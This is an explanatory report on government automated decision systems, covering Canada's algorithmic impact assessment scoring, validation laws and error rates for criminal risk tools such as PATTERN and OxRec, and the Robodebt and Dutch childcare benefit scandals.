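|---|---|---|
| Project, including whom it serves | 22 | 14 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm, including whether it can explain its results | 15 | 11 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 | 30 |
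| Data | 55 | 24 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 94 |

A score of 94 is 55.6% of the maximum. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76%. The system is therefore at Level III, or "high impact". The main consequences, in the 2023 text, are these:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert, with published findings | Same as Level II | At least two experts, with published findings |
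| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever the service is offered | Also published documentation about the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General, published for common results | Given to the person with any refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
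| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At Level III, the model can't stop anyone's payments by itself. This level doesn't yet account for the department's safeguards, which count toward a mitigation score. If that score is at least 80% of its maximum, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The department gets no deduction with 61 of the 77 points (79.2%), but one more point (80.5%) lowers its score to 79.9, or 47.3% of the maximum, and moves the system down to Level II. At that level, the model may stop payments without a human making the final decision, and the head of the department need not approve the system.

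The deduction gives departments a reason to plan safeguards early. But enough good answers about data quality, privacy or consultation can also remove the need for a human decision, which is odd because none of these would help a person whose form the model misread. A system that receives the deduction needs about 89% of the risk points to reach Level IV, the highest level.

The instructions tell staff who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because it earns fewer points, but incautious for questions about risk, because a department that has never looked into a danger scores the same as one that has looked and found little.

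### Who scores, and what counts as harm

Departments answer these questions about their own systems, and they have reasons to answer optimistically, because a higher level means more delay, expense and outside attention. They can do so without lying, because whether an effect on someone's income is "moderate" or "high" is a matter of opinion. In the invented example, a few such opinions would change the level. Soon after the launch, Fenwick McKelvey, a communications researcher at Concordia University, mentioned both the questionnaire format and the room for interpretation in the score as criticisms, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*.

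The officials who run the tool accept that the quality of assessments varies. Kaye (2024) interviewed two of them, Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, for *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, a study for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum. The officials said that technology staff often did the early assessments alone, and that the results improved once lawyers and specialists in the service took part. Their team gives advice and feedback, but departments do not have to ask for it.

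Defenders of self-assessment can also argue that a department knows its system best and that the assessment is meant to change the design while changes are still easy to make. A little evidence supports this. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), university students played the roles of people developing an AI system and completed one of three assessments, Canada's among them. Some changed their view of the system's risks, though they also doubted that the forms could foresee or prevent much harm. Students have no product to launch or budget to protect, so they were probably more open to bad news than a real project team would be.

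Peer review is the main outside check, but the department chooses the reviewer. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows reviewers to be academics, civil society researchers, experts from other governments or private vendors. It recommends consulting affected groups where possible. A Level I system needs no review, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I also avoids the check most likely to reveal the mistake.

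A more basic objection applies even when the assessor is honest and independent. Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that somebody must first decide which harms count as impacts and what to measure in their place, and that harms left out of that decision do not appear in the results. Canada's weights are an example. Data can contribute 55 points, but effects on people and the environment can contribute only 52. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision, and no points anywhere else, would score 60, or 36%, which would put it at Level II.

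No real system would score like that, and every other kind of analysis has the same problem. In the dispute over COMPAS, for example, both sides had data but disagreed about which errors to count. One advantage of the questionnaire is that its weights are public, so a critic can do this arithmetic and propose different weights. The government has changed the questions several times.

### Revisions and compliance

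The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) provided for a review of the directive every six months, but by 2023 the interval was two years. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* identified some large gaps, which included decisions about federal employees and bias in the model itself, as opposed to its data. The April 2023 amendments dealt with both. They also required departments to analyse effects by sex, age, disability and other characteristics from Level II upwards.

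The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding the word "accuracy" to the duty to test. The 2023 text required valid data and processes to test for bias and other unfair influences, but did not expressly require departments to measure how often a system was wrong. The review also proposed that departments record complaints and the occasions when staff overrode a system, and use these records to correct faults. Such records would be valuable because they come from real cases rather than a forecast. But officials wanted to drop the duty to release source code, since it applied to no other government software.

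The same document proposed ways to "increase and verify" compliance. Before each system launched, a senior official would have to sign a summary of how it met the directive, and the Treasury Board's staff would publish an annual overview. These proposals came five years after the directive took effect. The current instructions require departments to approve and publish their assessments. Systems that predated the June 2025 revision had until June 24, 2026 to comply with it, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

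Departments were slow to publish their assessments. Research Money cited a newspaper report that there had been only one at first, by the Treasury Board itself. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later counted 18. Kaye found 22 in August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, which listed 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. Many of them have nothing to do with decisions about individuals, and some are too old for the directive to cover or are still in development, so the register does not show that the other departments ignored the directive. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that 86% of the systems are for internal use, but some internal systems still need an assessment, such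 as a tool that scores applications for an officer. To work out a compliance rate, someone would have to go through the register and decide which systems the directive covers.

Das and colleagues also found that the register's entries describe the technology much better than they describe the people around it. The entries generally leave out how much discretion staff have, what training they get and how they deal with uncertain results. Das and colleagues warn that the register could become a "performative compliance exercise". They studied the text of the register, so their findings cover what the government discloses, not how officials use the systems. Still, human involvement is the main protection at Levels III and IV, and a reader can't judge it without knowing what the human does.

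### What follows from a bad assessment

The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law requiring environmental assessments forbids only uninformed decisions, so an agency may go ahead with an unwise project once it has honestly described the damage. Critics expect algorithmic assessments to have the same weakness, putting a document on file without changing the system.

Canada's directive is stronger than that in one respect, because a high score brings additional duties. But no score prohibits a system, and the directive does not require a department to follow its peer reviewer's advice. It also leaves out the AI Now Institute's proposals for public comment and a separate right to challenge the assessment. A person can still challenge a decision through whatever appeal exists.

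*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), by the law professor Andrew Selbst, argues that an assessment has two purposes, to make an organization think about harm early and to leave a record others can learn from, and that the second can succeed even if the first fails. The same thinking was behind later duties, including impact assessments for American federal agencies and the European Union's fundamental rights assessment.

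Immigration lawyers in Canada have used these assessments to learn about the systems that affect their clients' cases. Kaye reports that the immigration department's assessments are the main public source on those systems for Will Tao, a British Columbia lawyer who has criticized the process. In early 2024 the department published an unusually full analysis with its assessment of a work permit tool. Tao and other lawyers, who had requested such analyses before with little success, learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorized applicants. A lawyer who knows that country of origin matters can ask why, although the assessment may not explain it.

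The benefit depends on people knowing there is something to look up. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* include a machine-learning model that helps decide which older employment insurance claims staff should recalculate, with a raw score of 30 and a rating of Level I. As a safeguard, officers will recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. But Level I requires no notice, so a client whose claim the model did not select may have no reason to ask.

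## Laws requiring validation of criminal risk tools, from 2018

In 2018 and 2019, Congress, Idaho and California passed laws about how well criminal risk tools perform, whereas Canada's assessment records what a department expects of its system. The federal and California laws require testing. Idaho's law only ensures that outsiders can test the tools.

### Three statutes compared

| | First Step Act (federal, 2018) | Idaho (2019) | California SB 36 (2019) |
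|---|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | The risk tool for federal prisoners | Tools for bail and release before trial | Tools that county pretrial agencies use |
| Who tests | The Justice Department | Anyone who wants to | Each agency that uses a tool |
| How often | Every year | No schedule | By July 1, 2021, then at least every three years |
| On what data | In practice, people released from federal prison three or more years earlier | No rule | The agency's latest data, or a similar California jurisdiction's |
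| What the public gets | The tool and the yearly review | Everything the builder used to build or validate the tool | Questions, points, weights and validation studies, plus yearly figures on release |
| After a bad result | The department must reduce disparities as far as possible | No set consequence | The state's court council recommends ways to reduce bias |

Idaho's bill, as introduced, would have set the strictest rule of the three. It would have required proof that a pretrial tool was free of bias before anyone used it, the sponsor wrote in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*. The final law has no such requirement. Fairness measures conflict with one another, which is a good argument for leaving the requirement out, but legislators did not replace it with another test.

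The rest of the law has strong rules against secrecy. Under *Idaho Code § 19-1910*, defendants can review all the calculations and data behind their own scores, though somebody still has to pay a statistician to make use of that access. Nobody may use trade secrets to keep a tool's records out of a court case. Similar rules for sentencing would have let Eric Loomis see how COMPAS weighted his arrests. The law's definition of a tool is broad enough to cover a paper grid. The law took effect in July 2019 and was the first of its kind in any state, according to *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), a notice from the privacy group EPIC.

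The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) defines validation as a test of both accuracy and bias by gender, race or ethnicity. The bill set a deadline of January 1, 2021, which later moved to July 1, according to *Pretrial Release*, a page from the Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts. The rule about local data matters because many counties use tools from other states. The Judicial Council of California (2024) lists seven counties using a tool from Ohio and four using versions of one from Virginia. One of the seven, Sierra County, has only about 3,000 residents, so it may well need to use another county's data.

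Some agencies do validate their tools. Sonoma County (2023), for example, completed a second validation using data up to January 2022. According to Siskiyou County's *SB36 Pretrial Compliance*, the Judicial Council must keep a list of the agencies that comply. The document's summary of the law mentions no fine or ban for those that don't. Counties also have leeway in how they respond when a study finds bias. The Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) made four general recommendations and left each county in a state pilot program to find its own strategy.

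### Two measures of accuracy

Validation studies usually lead with the area under the curve, or AUC, the ranking measure by which researchers judged COMPAS in California. Suppose a tool gives six people a percentage chance of rearrest. The three who are later rearrested had forecasts of 80, 60 and 30, and the other three had 70, 40 and 20. Pairing each person from the first group with each from the second makes nine pairs. The rearrested person has the higher forecast in six of them, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. In general,

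$$\text{AUC}=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The AUC depends only on the order in which the tool ranks people. If the tool's makers halved every forecast, the AUC would still be 0.67, even though the average forecast would fall from 50% to 25% and half of the people would still be rearrested.

Checking calibration catches this by comparing forecasts with results. Of the people given a 30% chance of rearrest, about 30% should be rearrested. But a tool that gave all six people a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated and useless for telling them apart. Good overall calibration can also hide errors that cancel out, such as forecasts 10 points too high for one group and 10 points too low for another of the same size.

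Neither measure shows whether arrests are a fair stand-in for crimes, or where an agency should set the cutoff between "medium" and "high" risk. There is also no agreed pass mark. The US Justice Department's researchers call an AUC of 0.714 or more "strong", while Dutch inspectors call anything from 0.7 to 0.8 "reasonable". A law that requires validation therefore needs to specify both a measure and a minimum score.

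### PATTERN: errors found and errors that remain

The First Step Act led the Justice Department to create PATTERN, a points system that predicts whether a federal prisoner will be rearrested or returned to prison within three years of release. It has separate scales for men and women, and for any reoffending and violent reoffending. The resulting risk level affects how long people stay in prison. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) explains that eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit toward early release or transfer for every 30 days in programs, or 15 days if they stay at minimum or low risk. Prisoners at medium or high risk must petition the warden before their credits count.

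A 24-year-old man with five criminal history points, no violence on his record, no diploma and an untreated drug problem would score 51 on the general scale, with 35 points for his age and 16 for his history. That is medium risk, which runs from 40 to 54. If he earned a diploma (−2), finished residential drug treatment (−4) and completed four other courses (−9), his score would fall to 36, which is low risk. The same steps would lower his score on the violence scale from 26 to 19, which is also low risk. A man over 60 with the same record would score 16 on the general scale without taking any courses.

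The Bureau of Prisons began using PATTERN in January 2020. A year later, the first required review found discrepancies in how its developers had scored, coded and specified the items. Some were typing errors in the published scoring guide, which the bureau corrected on its forms. The weights also had to be recalculated from corrected data, and the rebuilt version 1.3 came into use only in spring 2022. Prisoners' ratings were therefore based on weights from faulty data for more than two years, although the statutory review did find the problem without a lawsuit.

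The U.S. Department of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* reported AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for the new version of the tool. The August 2024 review, which appears to be the latest published, covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. The AUCs for three-year reoffending, based on each person's last assessment, were 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women. The risk levels also separate people well. Among men, 10% of the minimum-risk group reoffended, compared with 31% of the low-risk group, 59% of the medium-risk group and 78% of the high-risk group.

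The errors are still large, and they differ by sex. If medium and high scores count as predictions of reoffending, the general scale wrongly flagged 29% of the men who did not reoffend and missed 30% of those who did. For women, it wrongly flagged 11% and missed 64%. Among women rated high, 70% reoffended, a lower rate than among men rated high. The violence scale predicts a rarer event, which usually means a larger share of false alarms, and 68% of the men it rated medium or high had no violent arrest within three years.

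The false positive rate on the men's general scale was 41% for Black men and 19% for white men. Part of that gap follows from different rearrest rates, as with COMPAS. Comparing people who have the same score avoids that problem, so the next table gives each group's reoffending rate minus the rate for white people with the same score, in percentage points. A negative number means that PATTERN overstates the group's risk relative to white people.

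| Group | Men, any reoffending | Women, any reoffending | Men, violent | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9* | −2.1* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4* | +2.2* |

\* Not statistically significant.

PATTERN overstates Black men's risk of any rearrest and understates their risk of a violent one, so taking a few points off every Black man's score would correct the scale for any rearrest but make the violent scale less accurate. It also underestimates Native American men's risk so much that more than half of those it rated minimum or low risk reoffended.

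The National Institute of Justice calls this disparity its "leading concern". The attorney general moved the cutoffs in 2022, which reduced the racial gap in risk levels, and the bureau has been trying to collect reconviction data to use instead of arrests. But all four reviews reported that the tool predicts differently by race, and the gap on the general scale for Black men and women had grown since the previous review. The department kept using PATTERN throughout. The duty to reduce disparities "to the greatest extent possible" has no deadline, and a prisoner may find it hard to enforce. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia dismissed the case of a man who argued that PATTERN did not meet the statute's terms and had deprived him of credits.

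The reviews have also fallen behind their yearly schedule, appearing in January and December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024. Because each review requires three years of results, even the latest one covers people who left prison before staff began using PATTERN, so the reviewers calculated their scores afterward from old records. The next review was to be the first to include people whom staff had scored before release.

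Scores may be less accurate in daily use than in a study. For example, staff count prisoners on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes as enrolled, but the researchers did not. GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, found inaccurate records of program participation, which matter because completing programs lowers a prisoner's score. It also found that only about 75% of new arrivals had their first risk assessment on time. The department's separate duty to report to Congress on the Act expired in 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by March 2026.

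### What judges do with a score

A tool can pass every test above and still not improve decisions, because a judge may ignore it or rely on it in the wrong cases. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions and to release defendants at low or moderate risk without cash bail, unless the judge gave a reason not to. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change.

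Judges in Kentucky changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also rose. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends. The economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants with the same score, so that disparity came from human review.

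Opponents of risk tools have overstated findings like these. *The Black Box of Bail Algorithms* (JURIST, 2019), a commentary by the head of a bail industry association, cited a paper in the Minnesota Law Review, the journal that published Stevenson's, as showing that such tools mostly do little good and often do harm. Kentucky's experience reflects one state's law and its judges' habits, and a before-and-after study cannot fully separate the law's effects from those of other changes in the same years.

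Single cases are even harder to interpret. In 2018 a court commissioner in Dane County, Wisconsin, told reporters that one man's bail decision had been a "close call". The score favored release without cash, and the commissioner agreed. PBS Wisconsin reported that the man came to court two months later but failed to appear in October. Nobody can say whether the score helped, because the commissioner might have released him anyway.

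Dane County was running an experiment that could answer the question across many cases. Its tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss court or be rearrested. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) explained to county staff in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from June 2017 to December 2019, officials gave the court the score for half of the eligible defendants and withheld it for the rest. Because defendants were assigned to the two groups at random, a consistent difference between the groups would be due to the court having the score.

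The statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2023, from preliminary data, that the score had little overall effect on bail decisions or on what defendants did afterward. They found hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues used the trial to test whether the score helped judges choose the right people for cash bail. They found no improvement in accuracy, and following the algorithm alone would have done worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

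That last result supports keeping a human in charge, at least in Dane County. It does not show that the human catches the tool's mistakes, which is the usual assumption behind laws requiring human review. A judge who mostly disregards the tool's scores limits the harm from inaccurate scores but also loses much of the benefit of accurate ones.

### The Netherlands: seven years with the wrong formula

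Dutch probation officers must complete OxRec, a risk tool developed by Oxford University researchers, when they advise prosecutors and courts. It estimates the chance that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within two years, and officers used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. A February 2026 review by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"), concluded that OxRec had not worked as its makers intended at any time since its launch in 2018.

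The probation services had paid for a validation first. The tool's makers had derived its weights from people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, and on Dutch probation cases the AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.68. The forecasts were also too high, so the makers lowered everyone's forecast in the same way, which improved the average forecast but could not improve the ranking of people by risk.

Then the services built the tool into their own software and swapped the formula for people who had been in prison with the one for people who had not. They also entered the wrong weight for drug problems and treated everyone as having no severe mental illness. To avoid asking about ethnicity, they gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one.

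The inspectors ran combinations of answers through the software with and without the faults. The faults produced the wrong risk category for general reoffending in about 21% of combinations, too low in 14% and too high in 7%. For violent reoffending, the category was wrong in about 6%. The shares among real cases may be different. The inspectors did not examine how the errors affected probation advice or sentences.

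A validation study could not have caught the swapped formulas, because the researchers did their own calculations and the fault was in the services' software. Comparing a few dozen of the software's results with hand calculations would have revealed the error. The American statutes do not clearly require this check either, although an outsider could do it using the points and weights that California publishes.

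Officers could depart from OxRec if they gave reasons, but their final judgment matched its result in 78% of cases. They may have reached the same view independently, but their working conditions encouraged deference. The software showed officers the score just before asking for their own conclusion, without showing which answers had raised it. A training podcast compared their unaided judgment to tossing a coin. Some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said the score could be decisive when they were in doubt. The swap went uncorrected until inspectors read the code in 2025.

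The review also criticized OxRec's use of income and neighborhood, which can stand in for ethnicity. A law professor raised the neighborhood problem in 2020, and the services replied that this factor changed the forecast by only 0 to 2% on average. If so, they could have dropped it with little effect on the forecasts overall. In answers to parliament published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house, the government said that such distinctions can be lawful under strict conditions and that the services were looking into possible discrimination.

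The inspectors thought it logical to suspend OxRec if the probation services could not fix it quickly, but noted the services' warning that a suspension would seriously disrupt their work. The services later paused it with the agreement of prosecutors, the courts and the prison service. The Dutch justice ministry wants the services to resume using OxRec once they have made all the improvements, because it expects the repaired tool to make probation advice more efficient and consistent.

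## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, from 2019

Australia's Robodebt had a more basic fault than OxRec, whose software departed from the formula its makers had tested. Robodebt's formula was itself wrong for many of the people it was applied to, and no law allowed the government to raise debts with it. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used it to demand about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 current and former welfare recipients. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits. Both schemes continued for years after government lawyers had warned about them.

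### How averaging created debts

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so recipients report their income every two weeks. The tax office has figures from employers, but these often cover a whole year. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first class action settlement over Robodebt, describes how the software divided the employer's figure evenly between fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person could not explain the difference, the software treated the average as their true income.

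Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. She has no income from January to June and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Her employer reports the A$26,000 for the whole financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June. In this simplified example, the first A$100 of fortnightly income doesn't affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

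| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging (26,000 / 26) | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due, according to the average | None claimed | A$50 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the alleged debt is A$5,850, and a 10% penalty raises it to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income from July to December, but that does not cancel the error because she claimed no benefit then.

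Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, quotes a former student who had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a study allowance. The department averaged the student's earnings over the whole year. Cases like this were common. The blog cites official statistics from 2014 in which about 53% of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

Before Robodebt, the government treated a discrepancy between tax and benefit records as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt treated the discrepancy itself as proof, according to the overview by the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week. The commission found "no meaningful human intervention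 in the calculation and notification of debts" in the online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

As with Michigan's MiDAS, failing to respond counted against people. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By January 27, 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

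### Warnings that changed nothing

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, ministers received a briefing that said the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the cabinet proposal said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would assess income in the same way as before. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

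The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began investigating Robodebt after a press outcry in late 2016. The department first supplied a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report found many technical problems but concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

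People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace an official's decision with its own. Murphy counts about 29 tribunal decisions up to May 2017 that rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. The department corrected those cases but continued to use averaging for everyone else. It never appealed the decisions, so it avoided the risk of a binding court ruling. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so people with the same problem were unlikely to know that others had won.

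Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, set out the legal objections to averaging in an article. In 2018 a tribunal member relied on the article in another ruling against the government, and the Department of Social Services then asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In a draft received in August 2018, the firm advised that the government could not determine someone's entitlement by averaging. Officials never had the advice finalised, and averaging continued for another 15 months.

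### Two concessions and two settlements

Two Federal Court lawsuits ended the practice. In the first, brought by Madeleine Masterton, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The case still prompted officials to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. On November 19, 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. Eight days later, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, it agreed to a court declaration that such a debt was invalid.

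A class action followed, which was much harder to end by conceding one person's debt. The Solicitor-General advised in May 2020 that the government was certain to lose on the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself. The government then promised to refund about A$751 million to some 381,000 people and cancel the unpaid debts. (The commission put the refunds slightly lower, at A$746 million.) In November 2020, on the day set for trial, the government agreed to pay a further A$112 million, including legal costs. Most of this was in effect interest on the money it had taken, and the roughly 394,000 people who benefited received an average of under A$300 each.

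Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. The royal commission reported in July 2023 that there had been dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The class action's lawyers appealed the first settlement in September 2024, relying on new evidence about senior public servants, according to LSJ's *Historic $475m Robodebt settlement to compensate victims for crude and cruel scheme*.

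The government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. The court approved the settlement on June 23, 2026, according to *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page from Services Australia, the agency that administers Australia's welfare benefits. The agency also lists A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The broadcaster SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. That works out to an average of A$3,800 each. Some will wait until at least mid-2028 for an individual assessment.

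This settlement brought the total cost of refunds, canceled debts and compensation to about A$2.4 billion, according to Carney (2026) in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Carney counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, while the court's figure was 433,000 people with averaged debts. Fraser and Stardust note that the class action's settlement orders set no binding precedent for other automated systems.

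### What Australia has enacted

The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations about automation. First, the government should consider legislation to create a consistent legal framework for automated government services. Under that framework, people affected should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language on their websites how the automated process works, and experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Second, the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

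Other recommendations addressed the failures more directly. Budget proposals would have to state whether they needed new legislation, include any legal advice on the question, and say whether the government's own solicitor agreed with that advice. The tribunal's successor would publish significant social security rulings. These rules would apply to paper processes as well as software.

The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, fully or in principle. The commission's list also includes an unnumbered 57th, to repeal the section of the freedom of information law that protects cabinet documents. The government left this one out of its count, although the misleading proposal behind Robodebt was prepared for cabinet.

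Parliament strengthened the Ombudsman's powers through changes that took effect on February 15, 2025 (Australian Public Service Commission, *Enhanced oversight of the APS*). Agency heads and their staff now have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman's investigations, and the Ombudsman has wider access to records (Parliament of Australia, *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024*, 2024). The changes address one of the ways officials protected Robodebt, but their effect still depends on the Ombudsman being willing to challenge a weak legal opinion.

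OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), the information commissioner's guidance consultation, describes a 2024 privacy law with a disclosure duty that starts on December 10, 2026. Organizations covered by the law, including federal agencies, must put information about certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The law firm Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* lists what they must disclose: the kinds of personal information their programs use, the kinds of decisions the programs make alone, and the kinds in which a program does something substantially and directly related to the decision. The government could have met this duty for Robodebt by disclosing that it used tax records to decide on debts, without mentioning averaging.

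The broader framework does not exist yet. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarizes a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead the framework's development, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill that September. It would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let humans override high-risk ones and offer a fast review, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The government was unlikely to support the bill while consultations on its own framework continued, according to a news report on Chaney's website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). In late November the bill tracker OPAX listed no progress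 since the bill's introduction.

Agencies have continued to automate. Chaney's announcement describes an algorithm that made the final decision on older people's care funding for most of a year. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and pressure from the Senate, the government let staff correct results, but only those that were "clearly incorrect". *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that some automated penalties for people on unemployment payments were about to resume, more than two years after the government began suspending them over IT errors and failures to apply the law. A bill discussed by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) would let a computer decide a disabled person's support needs and access to funding, with guidance whose content the bill did not specify.

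Carney concludes that individuals now have adequate ways to correct a wrong decision about themselves, but that the reforms do little to prevent faults that affect everyone in a program. The 29 tribunal rulings support this, since each person who appealed got a remedy while the system kept making the same error for people who did not appeal.

### The Dutch scheme: a risk score and an all-or-nothing rule

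The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, based on a family's expected income and childcare costs, and settles the final amount later. Parents pay part of the cost themselves. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being told why they had scored highly. For part of this period, the model used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as one of its indicators.

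The model only selected people for checks, while the recovery rules determined how much a mistake cost them. Suppose a family's childcare costs €11,500 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parents must pay €1,500, but they can prove they paid only €1,000. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit slightly. The authority read the law as saying that parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost were entitled to nothing, so this family would have to repay the whole €10,000. If officials also labeled the parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, they lost the chance of a personal payment plan.

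For years, parents who went to court usually lost because the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority had to take account of the costs parents had actually paid. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt had been correct but had no effect beyond each case. The Dutch authority followed the Council of State's rulings, but until October 2019 those rulings enforced a rule that the court later abandoned.

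Many of the wronged families came under suspicion without being flagged by the risk model. In a well-known case, investigators suspected fraud at a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the agency, and correcting the risk model would not have prevented this.

In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported on the tax authority's use of nationality data. Applicants had to be Dutch or lawfully resident, so the tax authority had a reason to check residence status, but the regulator found that it did not need to use Dutch or foreign citizenship as a risk indicator and that doing so was unlawful and discriminatory. The regulator also found that the tax authority had used nationality to search for organized fraud, and that in May 2018 it still held records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens,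 which it should have deleted years earlier. In December 2021, the regulator announced a fine of €2.75 million for the three violations. In April 2022, it added a €3.7 million fine over a separate blacklist, the Fraud Signaling Facility, where the tax authority had registered some 270,000 people, often wrongly.

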